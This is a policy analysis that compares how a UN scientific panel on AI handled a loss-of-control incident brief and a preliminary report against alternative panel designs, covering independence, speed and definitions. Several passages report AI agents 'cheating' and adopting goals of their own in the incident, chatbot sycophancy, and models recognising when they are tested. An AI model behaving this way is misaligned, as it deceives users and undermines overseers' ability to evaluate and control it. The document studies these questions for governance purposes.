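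A panel that chooses its own subjects can expect questions about its choices. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel took up this incident first, and why it saw a problem of AI agents rather than of secure design and company conduct. These questions are fair, and published criteria for choosing subjects would have helped the panel answer them. But letting governments choose creates a different bias, since they seldom commission reports they expect to dislike.

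### Scope and evidence

All seven designs were broad enough to cover the incident, which best fit the safety-focused IPAIS. The UN panel could cover it only because the agents were not part of a military system.

The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It had no right to further information, and it could not have done METR's work itself because governments had limited it to existing research.

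Any of the seven bodies could have used the same public material. The brief was possible mainly because the companies had disclosed the incident and METR had investigated it, and the UN panel's design had little to do with either. The incident also affected a second company, which must have made it harder to keep quiet. If a similar failure had affected only one developer, the panel might never have heard of it.

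The two designs with a plan for company evidence could have made a difference in such a case. The IPAIS might have learned of the failure if the developer had chosen to report it in confidence. The Observatory might have learned of it if a national law had required a report. Neither proposal could guarantee that companies or parliaments would make those decisions.

In the brief, the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Mulgan and colleagues wanted the Observatory's database to fill this gap. Other bodies now do part of this work. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points to incident databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to a forthcoming requirement under EU law to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. But the EU has deferred the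 AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

### Approval and speed

No government had to approve the brief. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. This cleared up a doubt critics had raised in July about whether states could filter what the panel published.

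The IPCC's two reviews of a draft take about 16 weeks, longer than the time between the incident and the brief. Line-by-line approval would have taken additional time.

How fast the other bodies would have been is conjecture, though their rules give some indication:

- The IPAI's steering committee would have met two or three times a year and its experts once. It is hard to see how it could have published before 2027.
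- GPAI held its town hall on generative AI five and a half months after ChatGPT came out. By 2026 the merged GPAI needed consensus among governments to approve a report, so the United States could have held up a text about an American company.
- The panel in Recommendation 1 could have matched the actual date, unless its steering committee had insisted on reviewing the brief first.
- The IPAIS could have been quick if governments had no say over the text, but it would have needed time to check any confidential material for trade secrets.
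- The Observatory's authors promised quick assessments, so it might have been as fast as the UN panel if it had relied on the same public material.
- The Bletchley report would have covered the incident in its next edition, unless Britain had agreed to an extra paper.

The UN panel was fast partly because it accepted less review. It published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same link. The Council on Foreign Relations had already pointed out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

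More review might have changed the press release. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. Yet the press release stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which goes much further than a finding about one incident and some related research. An IPCC plenary would have spent hours on that sentence. A second group of scientists could have questioned it in a day or two, without giving any government a veto.

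### Seven domains in three months

The preliminary report was a different kind of task. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the official page for the publication, the panel set out its findings in seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
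- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The list is close to Canada and France's 2018 mandate for the IPAI. Only one of the IPAI's six perspectives, geopolitical developments, has no near equivalent on the list. The main additions are security and reliability. An IPAI report might therefore have covered many of the same topics, if a member had asked for one.

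The panel wrote the report in the three months after its first meeting, in a three-day in-person plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings. The report cites 386 numbered references, or about 55 for each domain. At least ten works are listed more than once, including an OECD volume listed three times. The disclaimer describes members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous". These flaws suggest that the panel assembled separate contributions in a hurry, though they don't make the findings wrong. The panel presented the report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation was still to come.

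A slower panel would also have struggled to keep its figures current. In July the panel cited a study that found the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November METR estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months. The General Assembly had asked for a yearly report, but this figure needed updating in less than six months. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

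### How people received the report

Tanner and colleagues write that some participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July thought the report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others thought the discussion at the Global Dialogue remained abstract.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, saw this neutrality as a failure and called the report "a citation collage". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the UN's wider plans reinforce the concentration of power that the panel had warned about.

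IPAI's mandate was to guide AI policy, so its reports could have gone further, and the Observatory could have offered a model law. Either might have satisfied these critics better, but both would have faced the American objection that helped shape GPAI.

The panel was not completely neutral. It wrote that platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "are critical", and called a UN-based platform "one promising option". It also thought a Global Fund on AI, which António Guterres had proposed, might help pay for shared resources. These statements are mild, but two of them favour ideas from the UN, which houses the panel. A government delegate or an outside reviewer would probably have questioned them.

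Doubts about the panel's independence are harder to dismiss. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not explained how it handles donors, members' interests or internal disagreement. Dignum, who had served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, disclosed this in the article.

The panel's donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. None of them is an AI company, so the panel has so far avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, but the report barely meets that requirement, because it names the donors without giving amounts or conditions or separating money from in-kind support.

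The report also contains no declarations of members' interests. Members have to make them, but readers cannot see them. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN panel could adopt either method without asking governments to change its mandate. The IPAIS would have needed such rules even more, because it was to include company experts and rely on information from companies.

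Tucker and colleagues also wanted the panel to show where its members disagreed. The report records a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It describes conflicts between studies. For example, US research found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. But readers cannot tell whether any of the 40 members disputed a conclusion, or why. The interim Bletchley report did better in this respect because it recorded the Irish representative's objection to its general tone.

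### A definition without designers

In Tech Policy Press on 16 July, Eryk Salvaggio, an AI and humanities researcher at Cambridge, objected to the report's definition of AI. The panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". It said these systems infer from inputs how to produce outputs, with varying autonomy, and learn from "experience represented by data". The definition does not mention the people who build them.

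Salvaggio compared the UN panel's definition, which leaves out both design and objectives, with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives" and are designed to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision replaced the quoted phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives" and dropped the reference to design, which the EU's AI Act restored in 2024.

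Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", and thinks it makes companies' decisions look like natural behaviour. The panel wrote, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He replies that companies strengthened this habit through training on human feedback and then released the products. He contrasts the report with the IPCC, which states plainly that human activity causes global warming.

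The criticism of the definition is sound, and the panel could meet it with a short edit, but Salvaggio overstates how far the problem spreads. Elsewhere in the report, the panel notes that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". He himself quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. Contrary to his claim, the panel also acknowledges several limits of the benchmarks it relied on, including models that have memorised the answers, tests that have become too easy, and models that may recognise when they are being tested.

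Other designs might have produced a different definition. GPAI would probably have used the OECD's, because its members had endorsed the OECD Recommendation. By 2026 that definition no longer mentioned human-defined objectives either, so GPAI would have avoided only part of the criticism. Line-by-line approval could have helped more, because delegates tend to notice when a text departs from wording their governments have accepted, and many had accepted the OECD's. But delegates, particularly those from countries with large AI companies, might have weakened the sentence that blames design and deployment decisions.

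### Would a narrower panel have avoided the problem?

The IPAIS would have had less need for a general definition because its subject was the safety and security of AI models, and it could have listed the models it covered. Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted it to establish who was deploying models and where, so its reports would have had to name companies. This much is clear from the texts, and it favours the narrower design.

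Yet the September brief, which was narrower still and covered one incident at one named developer, drew almost the same objection. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds. It attributed the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. Tucker and colleagues replied in October that the panel then ignored its own warning, for example by comparing agents' written reasoning with motivated reasoning in people.

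Critics also argued that the panel should have given more weight to companies' legal liability. The panel had discussed liability but noted difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering very large losses. Its mandate prevented it from recommending a liability law, though it could have analysed one at greater length. The IPAIS would have had the same restriction, because its proposers wanted it to stay out of policymaking.

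The critics are only partly right that the panel neglected corporate failure. In its press release, the panel described the "immediate lesson" as one about overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but called the possibility that agents adopt goals of their own the "more insidious and grave concern". The critics would have ranked the two problems the other way round.

Narrowing the subject would not have settled that disagreement. A report on loss of control has to describe behaviour that developers did not intend, and almost any wording will seem either to excuse the company or to miss what is new about the system. A safety panel would have faced this difficulty on nearly every page. It might have handled the difficulty worse, because company employees writing for it would have had a reason to focus on what the model did rather than what their employer did. This is conjecture, but good rules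 on conflicts of interest would have had to address that incentive.

A narrow mandate would have prevented one complaint about the UN panel. In July, Tucker and colleagues could not tell why the panel gave so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and so little to inequalities and harms from existing systems. Readers of an IPAIS report would have known that it focused on safety because that was its assigned subject, though they would have needed other sources for topics outside it.

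The panel's preliminary report describes errors in machine translation for Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Systems have translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A safety panel could have included these errors as product failures, but it would have had little reason to examine why most languages lack the data and tests that would prevent them.

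The consultations before the Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups ranked safety first, while only governments ranked capacity-building first. A panel limited to safety would have suited most of the people consulted, but not the governments whose support it needed to continue.
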